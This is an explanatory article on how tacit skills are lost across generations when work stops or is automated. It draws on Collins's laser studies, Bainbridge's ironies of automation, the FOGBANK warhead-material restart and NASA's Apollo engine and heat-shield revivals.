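# Intergenerational Loss of Tacit Skills Through Dependence on Automation and AI

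## What tacit skill is and how a generation can lose it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. Explicit knowledge is what someone has recorded in documents, drawings, code or data that others can use. Most skilled work needs both. A surgeon, for example, learns some things from textbooks and others, which no textbook contains, from years of working beside other surgeons. Tacit know-how passes from experienced people to beginners mostly through shared work. When a machine takes over that work, the experienced may stop practising and the beginners may never start. A generation later, there may be nobody who can do the job unaided or rebuild the machine that does it. Engineers and psychologists were already worried about this with chemical plants and autopilots in the early 1980s, before the present wave of artificial intelligence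 (AI).

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that he knew how to ride a bicycle and how to swim but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. Writers on the subject have repeated these examples ever since. Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

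A drier definition is more useful for judging a loss. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes one from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two Edinburgh researchers who interviewed nuclear weapons designers. They define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store, copy and pass on by impersonal means. Tacit knowledge is whatever nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. It matters a great deal whether anyone can, because a successor who lacks a note that an expert could have written in five minutes is in a very different position from one who lacks something no note could hold.

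*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins's reply to two reviewers of his book on the subject, sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for incidental reasons, such as secrecy or an expert not realising what the learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living and working among its members. The book's summary on Chicago Reference uses cycling to illustrate the last two kinds. Staying upright is somatic, while getting through traffic is partly collective because it draws on what a society's road users take for granted.

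Collins thinks that relational and somatic knowledge could in principle be explained, but that nobody can yet foresee how to explain collective knowledge. Even when a skill can be explained, the explanation may not help a learner perform it, as with a physicist's account of balance. He also insists that the three kinds usually occur together. For instance, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable requires collective knowledge.

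### Copying a laser

The study that introduced Collins to the problem shows how hard the kinds are to separate in practice. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed physicists trying to build the new transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Higher pressure could give a gas laser more power, but it also tends to make the electric discharge that energises the gas collapse into an arc. The TEA laser avoided this by using very short pulses, fired across the laser's axis. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it early in 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America. The laser was a convenient case because it either works or does not, and because anyone who had already built the simpler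 version could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken in or sent out staff. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins traced, four involved a person moving for a longer period. The attempt that followed a visit often failed, and the builders had to go back or telephone again. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a middleman who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. Another British group, which started later and was not one of the seven, made what looked to its members like an exact copy of a working laser. They could not get it to fire or see why, and gave up.

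Contact could teach something as simple as where to put a component. Collins gave an example decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Physicists who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the lead had to be short. Theirs was too long, so its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes of current) was too high for the laser to work. Physicists who had been to a successful laboratory built a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

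Contact between laboratories could also pass on mistakes. One source laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory that received them found the machining impossible. But lasers worked perfectly well at another British laboratory, which had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

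This evidence does not prove that such knowledge cannot be written down. By Collins's account, the early articles were little more than claims to priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that researchers publish enough to show they have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Rival British laboratories answered visitors' questions but deliberately volunteered nothing. Collins mentioned a newer article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university was trying to follow it and had begun by phoning the people who wrote it, but he did not yet know the outcome. He acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and that such a new field probably suited his argument unusually well. Much of what the laser builders lacked was what Collins later called relational tacit knowledge, which can be made explicit.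 One sentence about short leads, for example, would have supplied that piece. The narrower finding is still worrying for anyone relying on an archive, because the records were not enough and even the physicists with working lasers did not know everything their lasers depended on.

In a later and much longer case, physicists in Moscow measured how slowly a ringing sapphire crystal loses its vibration, and reported quality factors (the higher the figure, the longer the ringing) of up to 400 million. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that for about twenty years nobody outside Moscow got much above 50 million. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, then hosted a Russian colleague in their laboratory for a week, and still failed. They passed 100 million in the summer of 1999, when he came back and worked some ninety hours with them in eight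 days. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which showed that the skill had been passed on. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, and part to Western doubts about the Russian results.

Tacit knowledge need not stay tacit. Collins describes several ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine: people talk and watch one another until the unobvious becomes obvious, scientists learn why a habit mattered, or the habit spreads so widely that nobody needs the explanation. Language models may have added another. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a model examples of novice and expert maths tutors responding to children's mistakes, and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then asked 456 people who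 had never tutored maths to respond to such mistakes, some with the model's guide, some with advice from interviews with expert tutors, and some with no help. Those with the model's guide came closer to the experts' scores than those with the experts' own advice. An expert's inability to explain a skill therefore no longer implies that nobody can write it down. However, typing a reply to a child involves no bodily skill, and the model needed examples of experts at work, which someone has to collect while there are still experts.

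Collins's remaining route is to build the procedure into a device that works when someone switches it on. Users then no longer need the skill. For a physicist with other things to measure, this is purely a benefit.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how building a skill into a machine affects the people who still work beside it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

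Her argument begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates every task he can work out how to automate and leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of the rest. The operators must also check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

Taking over an automated process by hand requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, whereas a novice overcorrects and the process swings back and forth around the target. Physical skill declines without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may be a novice again when they have to take over. By then something has already gone wrong, and handling it requires better than average skill.

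Taking manual control of a plant also requires understanding. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge gives the example of a subject the reader passed in a school exam and hasn't thought about since. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they will mostly forget classroom theory without practice. They also need a picture of what the plant is doing now. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, but someone who has just been called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

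Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. The operator also has to check the computer's decisions, even though the designer installed it because it decides faster and better than the operator.

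The people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had once run such plants by hand. Bainbridge reported some concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A plant can therefore look safe throughout these supervisors' careers even though it no longer gives anyone the hands-on training they had. This leads to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on human training.

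Bainbridge drew on experiments for the parts of this argument, but she had no measurements of a second generation of operators. Her claim about them was a prediction, which she expressed as "some concern." To maintain manual skill, she suggested that operators take hands-on control for part of every shift or practice on simulators, though she noted that simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Where a plant can be shut down simply and cheaply, she favored automatic shutdown over reliance on manual skill.

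Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs that work through long tasks with little supervision while a user approves their steps. They add that people who take up a new kind of task with an agent's help from the start may never develop the basic skills they would need to step in, whereas the first supervisors Bainbridge described had learned the job before it was automated.

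### Fading, never learning, and forgetting as an organisation

That complication is a reason to distinguish three kinds of loss. Skill fade is the decline of a skill in someone who no longer practises it, as may happen to airline pilots who seldom fly by hand. Failure to learn occurs when a newcomer never acquires a skill because a machine does the work through which people used to learn it. Organisational forgetting occurs when an organisation loses the ability to do something as people leave, records lapse or production stops.

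Doctors have their own names for the individual losses. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, call them deskilling and never-skilling, and add mis-skilling, in which a clinician picks up the machine's errors. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls the newcomer's case "upskilling inhibition" and warns of a generation of clinicians less prepared to work without AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor with long general experience can still be a beginner at a particular kind of case.

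Practice can refresh a skill that has faded, but not one that was never learned. Failure to learn is also hard to see, because a newcomer's work looks fine as long as the machine is running. The economist Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes an exchange in which novices do routine work and in return get close enough to an expert to absorb what the expert cannot write down. If a machine does the routine work more cheaply, the novice has less to offer.

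An organisation can lose a skill while the engineers who have it are still alive and capable, because they have retired or work for someone else. Cho and colleagues call this loss of expertise when experienced staff leave "corporate amnesia", and the most often cited case is the warhead material FOGBANK. If the former staff then die without having taught anyone, recovering the skill takes much longer. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that successors would have to go through something like the original invention again, and they use the Soviet bomb as evidence. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet physicists a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Part of that time went on producing plutonium in a country wrecked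 by war, so the delay is not a clean measure of missing know-how, but the physicists still had to learn how to build the bomb despite having the description.

### When a loss leaves people stuck

Plenty of skills disappear without anyone suffering for it. A later generation is stuck only if four conditions hold together:

1. Practitioners have lost the skill.
2. Beginners are not learning it.
3. Nobody can restore it in time from records, surviving hardware or fresh research.
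4. People need it, because the automation has failed or because they do not want to use it.

Much depends on how long "in time" is. An operator in one of Bainbridge's plants may have minutes, so a skill that a refresher course could bring back by next month is lost for that emergency. A government that wants to make a weapon again may have years. The fourth condition depends on design as much as on skill. If a plant can stop itself safely and cheaply, no disaster follows when its operators forget how to steer it through a fault. "Do not want to use it" covers machines that work but that people have come to distrust or can no longer get on acceptable terms.

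Working out square roots by hand meets the first two conditions about as well as any skill does. Many schools used to teach it, most of the adults who learned it have forgotten it, and few children learn it now. But nobody is worse off for the skill having nearly vanished. The method is entirely explicit, and old arithmetic books set out every step. Someone without the book could even discover an easier method, which is to guess the root, divide the number by the guess, average the guess and the result, and repeat. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1.5 leads to 1.4167 and then to 1.4142, which is right to four decimal places. People also hardly ever need the skill, since calculators are cheap and do not all fail at once.

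Cycling would pass the test too, for another reason. If everyone gave it up for sixty years, no manual could teach the balance, but a patient learner with a surviving bicycle would probably recover it within days, much as the first riders learned it with nobody to show them. Riding through a busy city would take longer to recover, because it also depends on other people in the street knowing what to expect from a bicycle.

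## Finding out what was lost: the warhead material FOGBANK

An organisation that can no longer make something it once made may have forgotten how, demolished the factory, or managed the restart badly. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside because each leads to missed deadlines and rising costs, but they need different remedies. Good records and well-taught apprentices don't help if the building contractor is a year late. FOGBANK, the usual example of organisational forgetting, is a useful case for learning to distinguish these causes, because auditors examined it in detail and the people who followed it disagree about what went wrong.

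FOGBANK is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads. The US government keeps its composition and purpose secret. The essay *how humanity forgot more than it ever knew* gives a typical account of how the ability to make it was lost. Much of the account is right, but it doesn't match the official dates and figures, and lost knowledge was only part of the problem. According to the essay, the government discovered in 2000 that it could no longer make the material, because the plant had closed, nearly all the experts had left and the paperwork was missing or incomplete. In this account, engineers then took five years and more than $69 million to work out how to make it again.

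### From closure to restart

Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, made FOGBANK in the 1980s. In the early 1990s, when no planned programme needed more of it, the government decided to stop production and dismantle the FOGBANK facility. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, the facility closed partly because the material is extremely hazardous. Only a pilot plant survived, and it could make small quantities for tests.

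The United States needed FOGBANK again because of a change in policy. It stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, and so decided to refurbish its old warheads instead of replacing them with new, untested designs. In 1996 the Department of Energy set up a programme to keep the old warheads in service for another 20 to 30 years, and in 2000 the programme was extended to the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. Refurbishing the W76 required fresh FOGBANK.

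The fullest account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the public summary of a secret report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which was in charge of the work, knew from the outset that FOGBANK was one of the programme's highest risks. The material was hard to make, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left. NNSA also had no facility for making the material in quantity.

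The first warhead NNSA refurbished, the W87, had gone more than $300 million over budget and about two years behind schedule, partly because it was difficult to restart a run-down production complex. In its review of that programme, NNSA had warned its planners not to count on being able to repeat something merely because they had done it before.

### How the plan failed

To limit the risk, NNSA planned to open a new FOGBANK plant early enough to relearn the process before full production began, and to practise in the pilot plant during construction. It also planned to develop a substitute that was easier to make.

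NNSA judged that two years would be enough to test and perfect the process, so it set March 2005 as the opening date for the new plant and worked backwards to a schedule with no slack for delays. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to follow the stricter rules for nuclear facilities, which required earthquake-proof equipment, among other things. The W76 programme manager could not settle the dispute because a separate office oversaw construction. He took the problem to headquarters, which did not resolve it either. The plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for learning to use it.

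The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when the money ran out because NNSA had moved funds from the W76 to other weapons it considered more urgent. NNSA paid for more pilot work in 2004, when it could see that the new plant would be late. This work showed that certain techniques had a large effect on the quality of the product, but NNSA did less of it than it had planned.

NNSA considered a substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it had made FOGBANK before and was confident that it could do so again. Its W87 review had warned about this assumption. NNSA also had better reasons. Computer models at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designs the W76's nuclear components, could not show conclusively that another material would behave in exactly the same way. The Navy, which would have to rely on the warhead, strongly preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests.

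In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found that its final batches of FOGBANK had problems. It declared a "Code Blue", which made FOGBANK a priority for all its laboratories and plants, and resumed work on the substitute. NNSA was making usable FOGBANK by the spring of 2008 but did not finish the first refurbished warhead until that September, a year late. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in the old warheads while it waited.

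By these dates, NNSA took about eight years from the start of the programme to get usable FOGBANK, or about two from the opening of the new plant, rather than the five years of the popular version. GAO breaks the $69 million overrun down into $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million for keeping the Texas plant that assembles the warheads on stand-by. The last item included keeping up the skills of technicians who were waiting to start on the W76. Some writers add the $23 million to the $69 million and get $92 million, which counts the substitute twice. The relearning itself therefore overran by roughly $22 million. Its total cost would also include whatever NNSA had already budgeted for the new plant and the pilot work.

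### The impurity

In 2009, Los Alamos explained what had been wrong with the material in a short *Nuclear Weapons Journal* article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* gives the article's title, and The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes and summarises it. Most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, so NNSA staff reconstructed it from historical records. They also needed a new facility that met modern health and safety requirements. The new FOGBANK was faulty because the reconstructed process made it purer than the old material.

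The makers in the 1980s had been relying on an impurity without knowing it, so they had never recorded, tested or controlled its effect. It came in with one of their ingredients, and their cleaning methods left some of it behind. This residue slightly altered the structure of the material, and a later stage of the process depended on that alteration. Modern cleaning removed more of the impurity, and the product got worse. Once the new team had traced the cause, they worked out how much the material needed. They now add the impurity in a separate step and monitor the amount.

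This fact complicates the account of FOGBANK as a case of lost know-how. Even if NNSA had interviewed every retired FOGBANK worker at length in 2000, none of them could have told it about the impurity. The physicists Collins studied similarly had lasers that worked for reasons they did not fully know. The original makers' ignorance did not stop them from producing FOGBANK as long as their ingredients stayed the same. If the supply had changed while the old plant was still running, they would presumably have had the same bad batches and been just as puzzled by them.

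They might have solved it faster, however. The original scientists had noted similar production failures, and a veteran who remembered them could at least have told the new team that the process sometimes went wrong in this way. Instructions could not record a dependency that nobody had noticed, but a jar of the original ingredient, or a file of routine chemical analyses, would have let someone compare the old supply with the new. An organisation that wants its successors to be able to restart a process therefore has some reason to keep samples of its ingredients as well as the instructions.

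### Forgotten, demolished or mismanaged

NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for FOGBANK or forgotten how to produce it. It responded to the charge in August 2009 with a list of questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces in full. NNSA said that it had to build a production line from scratch after the decision to dismantle the old one, and that it met the difficulties anyone should expect with a complex material. It conceded that many experienced staff had retired, and that this had "further complicated" the task.

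This disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. NNSA had kept at least some explicit knowledge, since its staff reconstructed the process from records, although GAO says the records were few. But the denial also covers knowing how to produce the material, and that part is hard to accept. In March 2007 NNSA had a plant, a reconstructed process and trained staff, but it could not make usable FOGBANK. Los Alamos, whose weapons work NNSA oversees, published its article about "lost knowledge" in the same year as the denial.

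NNSA's account better explains the impurity, because a new plant with new inputs can produce that kind of surprise even if nobody has forgotten anything. The account is also right that the missing plant was itself a problem, since even a team that remembered every detail of the 1980s process would have had to wait for a new plant.

The third explanation is bad management. *More Fog on FOGBANK* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) argues from the audit that poor planning and incompetent management contributed at least as much to the trouble as the shortage of trained people or modern buildings. It was a reply to a *Washington Post* article that had used the case to show the weaknesses of the whole weapons complex, including its lack of trained workers.

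The dates suggest that the relearning took about as long as NNSA had said it would. NNSA had expected to need two years after the plant opened, and the plant, which opened around March 2006, was producing good material by the spring of 2008. If it had opened on time, in March 2005, the same two years would have ended in the spring of 2007, well before the first warhead was due. GAO similarly observes that the plant and the programme were delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time. NNSA needed two years partly because knowledge had been lost, but bad management left it only one.

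This calculation may make the original schedule look better than it was. NNSA solved the problem with a crash effort that drew on its laboratories and on private companies, and it might not have made that effort if it had had a year to spare. Still, the dates are evidence against blaming the whole delay on lost knowledge. Some of the two years would have gone to getting a new plant working properly even if the old staff had been there to do it.

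They also count against the opposite error of understating the trouble. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, concluded from the Los Alamos article that NNSA had only needed to put some emphasis on restarting production. But the Code Blue gave the restart about as much emphasis as NNSA could, and it still missed its first deadline because nobody yet understood the material. Supporters of a new replacement warhead could cite FOGBANK as proof that the country could not keep refurbishing its old ones, and their opponents had good reason to make the trouble look small. The auditors had less of a stake in that argument, though their job was to look for management failures, which made them more likely to find some.

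### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

The argument that nuclear know-how can be lost is older than the FOGBANK affair. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the Edinburgh researchers MacKenzie and Spinardi, disputes the common view that the bomb cannot be uninvented. They argue that widely copied explicit knowledge will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But if building a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge specific to the job, a long enough pause in design and production, perhaps two generations, would destroy that tacit knowledge. People could still build nuclear weapons afterwards, but not simply by copying old drawings and surviving parts.

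In the reprint in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie sets out three kinds of evidence. The first is the wartime work at Los Alamos. The idea of an atomic bomb was essentially complete when the laboratory's first recruits heard their introductory lectures in April 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner even advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory needed several thousand staff and more than two years.

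MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. By then the laboratories had put much of their understanding into computer programs of up to a million lines, but the weapon designers insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. In their newspaper summary, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that no more than a few dozen Americans were fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling fast.

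The last body of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a nuclear bomb, such as the Soviet Union. Britain is perhaps the more telling example, because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb of 1945 and brought home experience as well as documents. The British copy still took longer than the original project, and its design turned out significantly different. Presumably a few returning scientists could not know everything that several thousand people had known between them.

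MacKenzie and Spinardi call this evidence strong but not conclusive, and they make three concessions. Later builders know from earlier programmes how hard the task is. They can pick up relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work. There may also be simpler ways to build a crude but working bomb. All three concessions would apply to other technologies that people might forget, since related skills usually survive and people who want a result badly enough may accept a cruder one.

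FOGBANK is a small test of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. It supports the argument because NNSA could not restore the process by copying it from the records, and had to discover something about the material that nobody had known before. The case also bears out their worry that, without nuclear tests, designers would have to rely much more heavily on explicit knowledge, above all computer simulation. In 2000 the simulations were not good enough to justify a substitute for FOGBANK, so NNSA needed a material that it no longer knew how to make. By 2007 better models had made the forgotten skill less necessary, and Los Alamos expected to certify the substitute by the end of 2009.

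The case gives weaker support to their view that recovering a lost skill may be as hard as acquiring it the first time. NNSA recovered the skill within about two years of opening a plant, and finished with a better understanding than the original makers had. But conditions were favorable, because the gap in production was well short of two generations and the pilot plant and some of the records had survived. The essay *Technically Lost* distinguishes between losing every original example of a technology and losing the awareness that it ever existed. Neither had happened to FOGBANK, which was still in the old warheads.

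NNSA also still had its laboratories, its budget and a customer. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions and a change in what the weapons mean to people. On that view, NNSA could recover the lost knowledge of how to make FOGBANK because the rest of the complex was intact. If the institutions had gone as well, nobody could have called a Code Blue.

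MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that people who revive a skill can't always tell whether it is the old skill or a new one. Modern archaeologists can make stone tools, but they can only partly tell whether they work the flint as its first makers did. With FOGBANK the method is certainly different, since the new makers deliberately add something that was originally left in by accident. NNSA says that the result meets its design requirements and is at least as good as the original. That is enough for most practical purposes, and it shows why a successor needs a clear test of the product even more than an accurate account of how it was originally made.

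### Other materials that nobody was making

The same audit describes a second material that NNSA had stopped making, a plastic in the B61 bomb. NNSA planned to reuse the plastic already in the bombs, and set its delivery dates before it had finished checking whether this would work. Tests then showed that the old plastic did not work properly under certain conditions. NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better one but failed because the new plastic did not keep its shape.

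This problem was solved without recovering a lost skill. US Strategic Command, which sets the military requirements, established that the troublesome conditions came from a 1960s specification and no longer applied. That made the old plastic acceptable, and NNSA could take more of it from other B61s it was dismantling. The government also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. Strategic Command could have saved NNSA much of the trouble, but GAO found that it took two years to tell NNSA the requirement was unnecessary, and that two more years passed before the requirement changed. Before paying to restore a lost capability, it is worth asking whether anyone still needs it and whether an existing stock would last long enough instead.

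FOGBANK is now commonly cited as a warning. In March 2020 Allison Bawden, a director at GAO, told Congress that future warheads would need newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. The War Zone reports that she cited the year's delay over FOGBANK as the precedent and said NNSA was working to rebuild its capacity to make high explosives. By then, those explosives had gone 27 years without production at scale, compared with about 17 years for FOGBANK, counting from the completion of the last original W76 in 1989 to the opening of the new plant.

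In none of these cases had a machine replaced the workers. Production stopped, and they retired or moved to other jobs. FOGBANK therefore cannot show how quickly experienced workers lose their skills when they only monitor an automated plant, or how quickly skills are lost when trainees learn by supervising one. NNSA could also see in 2000 that its plant was gone and its experts had left, and it had seven years' notice of when it would need them. Automation may not give such a warning, because an organisation that hands a task to AI still gets the product and may not notice that none of its staff could make it by hand.

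## Checking what records and hardware can restore: Apollo engines and heat shields

NASA still has the design documents for the Saturn V, the rocket that sent the Apollo astronauts to the Moon, and for its engines. A popular legend that someone at the agency lost the plans or threw them away is false, but NASA could not build another Saturn V from the documents alone. NNSA had kept few records of how it made FOGBANK, so its troubles cannot show how much good records can help. The Saturn V's engines are a better test, because their manufacturer tried to keep everything it could.

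### What Rocketdyne kept

The F-1 engine, five of which powered the first stage of the Saturn V, last flew in 1973. As NASA prepared to retire its Apollo hardware, some of its leaders saw that they might want the engine again, and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, set up an F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program. According to The Space Review's *A mighty thunderous silence*, the programme filled 20 volumes on subjects such as the injector, valves, engine assembly, thermal insulation and electrical cables. Rocketdyne also taped interviews with the people who had designed and made the engines, asking which parts had been difficult to produce and what tricks they had learned from building one engine after another.

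Those questions were well chosen because an interview can capture what Collins calls relational knowledge. Interviews are less useful for manual skills and do not help with something like the FOGBANK impurity.

NASA had F-1 engines as well as records. It had taken delivery of 98 production engines and launched 65. After Apollo, five of the remaining engines were in storage at its Michoud factory in New Orleans, and ten more were on display, still attached to their rocket stages. Rocketdyne had also run 2,771 test firings of single engines, so a later team would have known in detail how a good F-1 should perform.

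### Pricing a restart

In 1992, when NASA was considering the F-1 engine for proposed Moon and Mars missions, Rocketdyne worked out what restarting production would take. The company looked at the F-1A, a more powerful version it had demonstrated on two engines in the Apollo years. It also surveyed people with F-1 experience in engineering, quality control and manufacturing, and counted 248 still working and 76 retired but available if asked.

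A survey like this is cheap, and NNSA would have learned something from one before closing the FOGBANK plant. But a headcount does not measure what people remember after twenty years. The total of 324 could also hide a shortage in one trade. If all the welders had gone, even a large number of surviving engineers could not have replaced them.

Rocketdyne estimated that reopening the production line would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars. That was about 18 per cent of the cost of the original eight-year development, which was $1.77 billion in the same dollars. The estimate included $100 million for four test engines and a spare. Without them, the restart would cost about 12 per cent as much as the original development.

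The true figure would probably have been higher. According to The Space Review, the estimate apparently left out the cost of bringing the F-1's special test stands back into use. Every additional $177 million would have added ten percentage points. The estimate also came from the company that stood to win the contract. Rocketdyne did have a precedent, though, having restarted production of the Delta rocket's engine in 1989 after a gap of 21 years.

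Nobody found out whether the estimate was right. Rocketdyne priced each new engine at $15 million if NASA ordered at least 40, at a rate of 10 to 12 a year. The Moon and Mars programme had already lost political support, so NASA placed no such order, and the company stopped studying a restart before a lack of knowledge could end the attempt. NASA had other ways of getting to space, so lacking the engine did not leave it stuck in the sense that matters here.

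### Taking an engine apart

Twenty years later NASA was designing the Space Launch System, a rocket on the scale of the Saturn V, and was considering kerosene-burning boosters for it. Nobody in the propulsion department at its Marshall Space Flight Center had real experience with kerosene engines of that size. Two young engineers there, Nick Case and Erin Betts, suggested learning about them by dismantling an F-1. With a more senior colleague, R. H. Coates, they chose number F-6090, which Rocketdyne had assembled in December 1968. The engine was meant for a Moon flight that NASA later cancelled, and it had spent decades in storage.

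The drawings did not record everything about the F-1 engine. Rocketdyne's workers had built each one by hand, and every engine had quirks that nobody had documented. The designers were also working against a deadline, and they tested and changed parts until they were good enough. A final drawing therefore shows the design they settled on but not necessarily their reasons for choosing it.

The designers did not fully understand some parts of their own design. Early F-1s tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant began to rotate thousands of times a second and shook the engine to pieces. The designers fixed this with baffles, which are stubby barriers on the plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber. They found the layout by trial and error, and nobody knew whether it was the best one. Baffles take up space that could hold more injector holes, so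 they reduce the engine's power somewhat. A later engineer could copy the baffles from the drawing without being able to tell which ones the engine needed.

The team also lacked the special tools needed to open an F-1 without breaking it, since whatever Rocketdyne had used was lost or scrapped long ago. A contractor scanned the outside of the engine by projecting striped patterns of light onto it and photographing how they fell, and the team designed new tools from the scans. One bolt in the turbopump, which feeds propellant to the engine, needed a special adapter, which the team printed from metal powder in less than half a day. Once the engine was open, the contractor scanned every part, inside and out, to make a complete computer model.

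The engineers then took the gas generator from a second engine, F-6049, which had been on display at a Smithsonian museum, so they could fire it. A gas generator is a small rocket engine whose exhaust spins the turbine that drives the main engine's pumps. In the F-1, that turbine delivered 55,000 horsepower. All the seals and gaskets had hardened or rotted, and plastics had changed so much since the 1960s that making working replacements took a lot of chemistry work. In early 2013 NASA fired the generator 11 times, for 5 to 30 seconds each time. Dynetics, a company that hoped to build the boosters, then ran a second series of tests with Rocketdyne.

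NASA's *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion* says the tests were meant to gather data for a cheaper engine and give young staff practical experience. One manager said the experience would make them "smart buyers" of what industry offered. The project worked by that standard, but it fell far short of reviving the F-1. The gas generator was original 1960s hardware with new seals, so running it did not show that the team could make one. Nobody has rebuilt a complete F-1. Even firing an old one at Marshall was impractical, because NASA had converted the test facilities to other uses and nearby Huntsville had grown so much that the noise would probably have broken windows across the city.

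Dynetics and Rocketdyne also planned to redesign the old engine rather than copy it. Their F-1B would have reduced the combustion chamber and nozzle from 5,600 parts to 40 and replaced most of the F-1's intricate mechanical start-up sequence with computer control. With so few parts to join, it would no longer have needed the hand welding. Successors don't have to recover the old craft if they can get the same thrust from an engine that ordinary modern factories can make. NASA later stopped studying such upgrades, so the F-1B remained a design.

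The teardown suggests a way to find what a job needs but its records leave out. Everything that Case, Betts and Coates had to get elsewhere was missing from the file. They could not have found these gaps by reading the archive, because a set of drawings that omits the adapter for one bolt looks complete until someone tries to undo that bolt. To test any process it believes it has documented, an organisation can give the file to competent people who have never done the job, ask them to make one component, and log every time they have to ask somebody, examine an old example or guess.

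### Relearning a heat shield

NASA later remade and flew one piece of Apollo technology, the heat shield material Avcoat. Avcoat is an epoxy resin containing silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. It protected Apollo capsules returning from the Moon, which hit the atmosphere at about 11 kilometres a second. Marín (2026), in *Artemisa II*, compares how it works to sweating. As the resin heats up, it breaks down into gas and leaves a layer of char on the outside. The gas escapes through the char and carries off much of the heat, while the char gradually wears away.

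Apollo's technicians injected Avcoat, the heat shield material, by hand into a honeycomb, one cell at a time. After Apollo, NASA used it only on parts of the first space shuttles, and production stopped. When NASA needed a heat shield for Orion, the capsule for its new Moon missions, its engineers spent more than three years comparing eight materials. Textron, the original manufacturer, put Avcoat back into production for the comparison, and NASA chose it. John Kowal, who managed Orion's thermal protection, told SpaceNews that the hardest thing about Avcoat had been reviving the manufacturing technology so that the material performed much as it had on Apollo.

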